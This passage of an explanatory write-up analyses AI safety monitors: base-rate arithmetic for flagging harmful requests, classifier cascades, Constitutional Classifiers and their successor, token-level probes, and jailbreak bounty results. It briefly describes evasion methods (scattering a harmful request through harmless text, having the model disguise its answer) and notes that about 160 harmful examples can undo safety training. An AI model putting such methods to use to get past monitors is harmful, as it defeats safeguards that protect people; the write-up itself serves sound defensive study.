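The paper attributes the weak result on code to a lack of training signal, on the grounds that the states for such prompts are nearly perpendicular to both directions. But the gradient of a cosine has length

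$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial \cos(h, v)}{\partial h} \right\rVert = \frac{\sqrt{1 - \cos^2(h, v)}}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

which is largest when $h$ and $v$ are perpendicular. If the training data had contained such prompts, the loss would have pushed on them as hard as on any others. A likelier reason is that it contained few or none, and that what the model learned from plainer requests didn't carry over. The paper's own suggestion, to include disguised prompts when computing the directions, fits this explanation better.

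An attacker with access to the parameters can undo the training with about 160 harmful examples. The researchers think that changing so little of the model preserves its other abilities but also makes the training easier to reverse.

### When harmful requests are rare

Accuracy on a balanced test set is a poor predictor of a monitor's performance in use, where nearly all requests are harmless. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that detects 99 per cent of harmful requests and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless ones will raise about 100 false alarms for every harmful request it detects.

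| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Blocking every flagged request would turn away about 10,000 harmless requests to stop 99 harmful ones. Perfect detection would add one more correct flag, but reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would make about half of the flags correct. The useful figure for a monitor is therefore the share of harmful requests it detects at a very low false-alarm rate, which can't be determined from an AUROC of 0.99.

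Checking an answer repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. A 1,000-token answer checked every 25 tokens gets 40 checks. If each check had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 4 per cent of harmless answers would trigger at least one. False alarms tend to cluster within the same answer, so the true figure would be lower, but a threshold that suits a single check would still produce too many false alarms over 40.

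One remedy is to send flagged requests to a second, more accurate classifier instead of refusing them. Suppose the second classifier flags 95 per cent of the harmful requests it receives and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Of the 10,098 requests flagged by the first, it would flag 94 harmful and about 100 harmless ones, so nearly half of the final flags would be correct. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. If they tend to make the same mistakes, and the second flags 10 per cent of the harmless requests it receives, only about 9 per cent of the final flags would be correct.

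### Monitors in commercial use

Anthropic uses this kind of cascade to defend against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models to screen prompts and answers. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and required 23.7 per cent more computation.

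Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two ways around that system. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking text so that the prompt classifier missed it, or have the model disguise its answer so that the answer classifier couldn't interpret it without the prompt. Disguising answers can also make them less accurate. Two attacks of this type lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74 per cent to 32 per cent in one case and 49 per cent in the other.

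Their solution was a single classifier that first assesses the prompt alone, then monitors the answer as the model writes it, with the prompt in view. It often detected requests that were split into scattered pieces once the model began to combine them, which is the advantage of monitoring during generation. Paid testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, but if the two designs were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the new one would still occur about one time in four.

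The new classifier was also 50 per cent more expensive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put a smaller model in front of it, which screened everything and passed on about 10 per cent. Since the small model cost about a third as much per exchange, it still accounted for 77 per cent of the total, because

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 0.1} \approx 0.77$$

In the final system, a linear probe does the first screening, using hidden states that the main model computes anyway. The second stage combines a probe with an external classifier, because the two detect somewhat different signals. The compute needed for screening fell by another factor of eight. Eliminating the first stage's compute would explain a factor of about four, so the rest must come from a second stage that uses less compute or receives fewer exchanges.

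The probe gives a score at every token, but its training labels apply only to whole exchanges. To keep one odd token from triggering an alarm, Cunningham and colleagues average the score $z$ over the last $M$ tokens during training:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

With $M = 4$ and a threshold of zero, scores of −3, −3, 6 and −3 average −0.75 and raise no alarm. If the scores change from −3 to a steady 2, the average becomes positive at the third harmful token, so a monitor that averages during deployment as well as training reacts slightly late. A second change to the training puts most weight on the tokens that best indicate harm. The probe can then score "Write a" as harmless even when the exchange turns out to be harmful. Averaging may also explain why probes on generated tokens work here, while those that *Any-Depth Alignment* tested one token at a time did poorly.

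Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges, or 500 in a million. If 100 in every million were harmful, as in the earlier example, at most a fifth of the flags could be correct, a large improvement on one in a hundred.

Google has also added probes to production versions of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

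Attackers can target probes as well as the model's own refusals. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's final system, meaning a single method that would get it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. Paid testers had found none for the earlier two-stage system either, but experts outside the bounty programme did find some, using automated tools and considerable effort.
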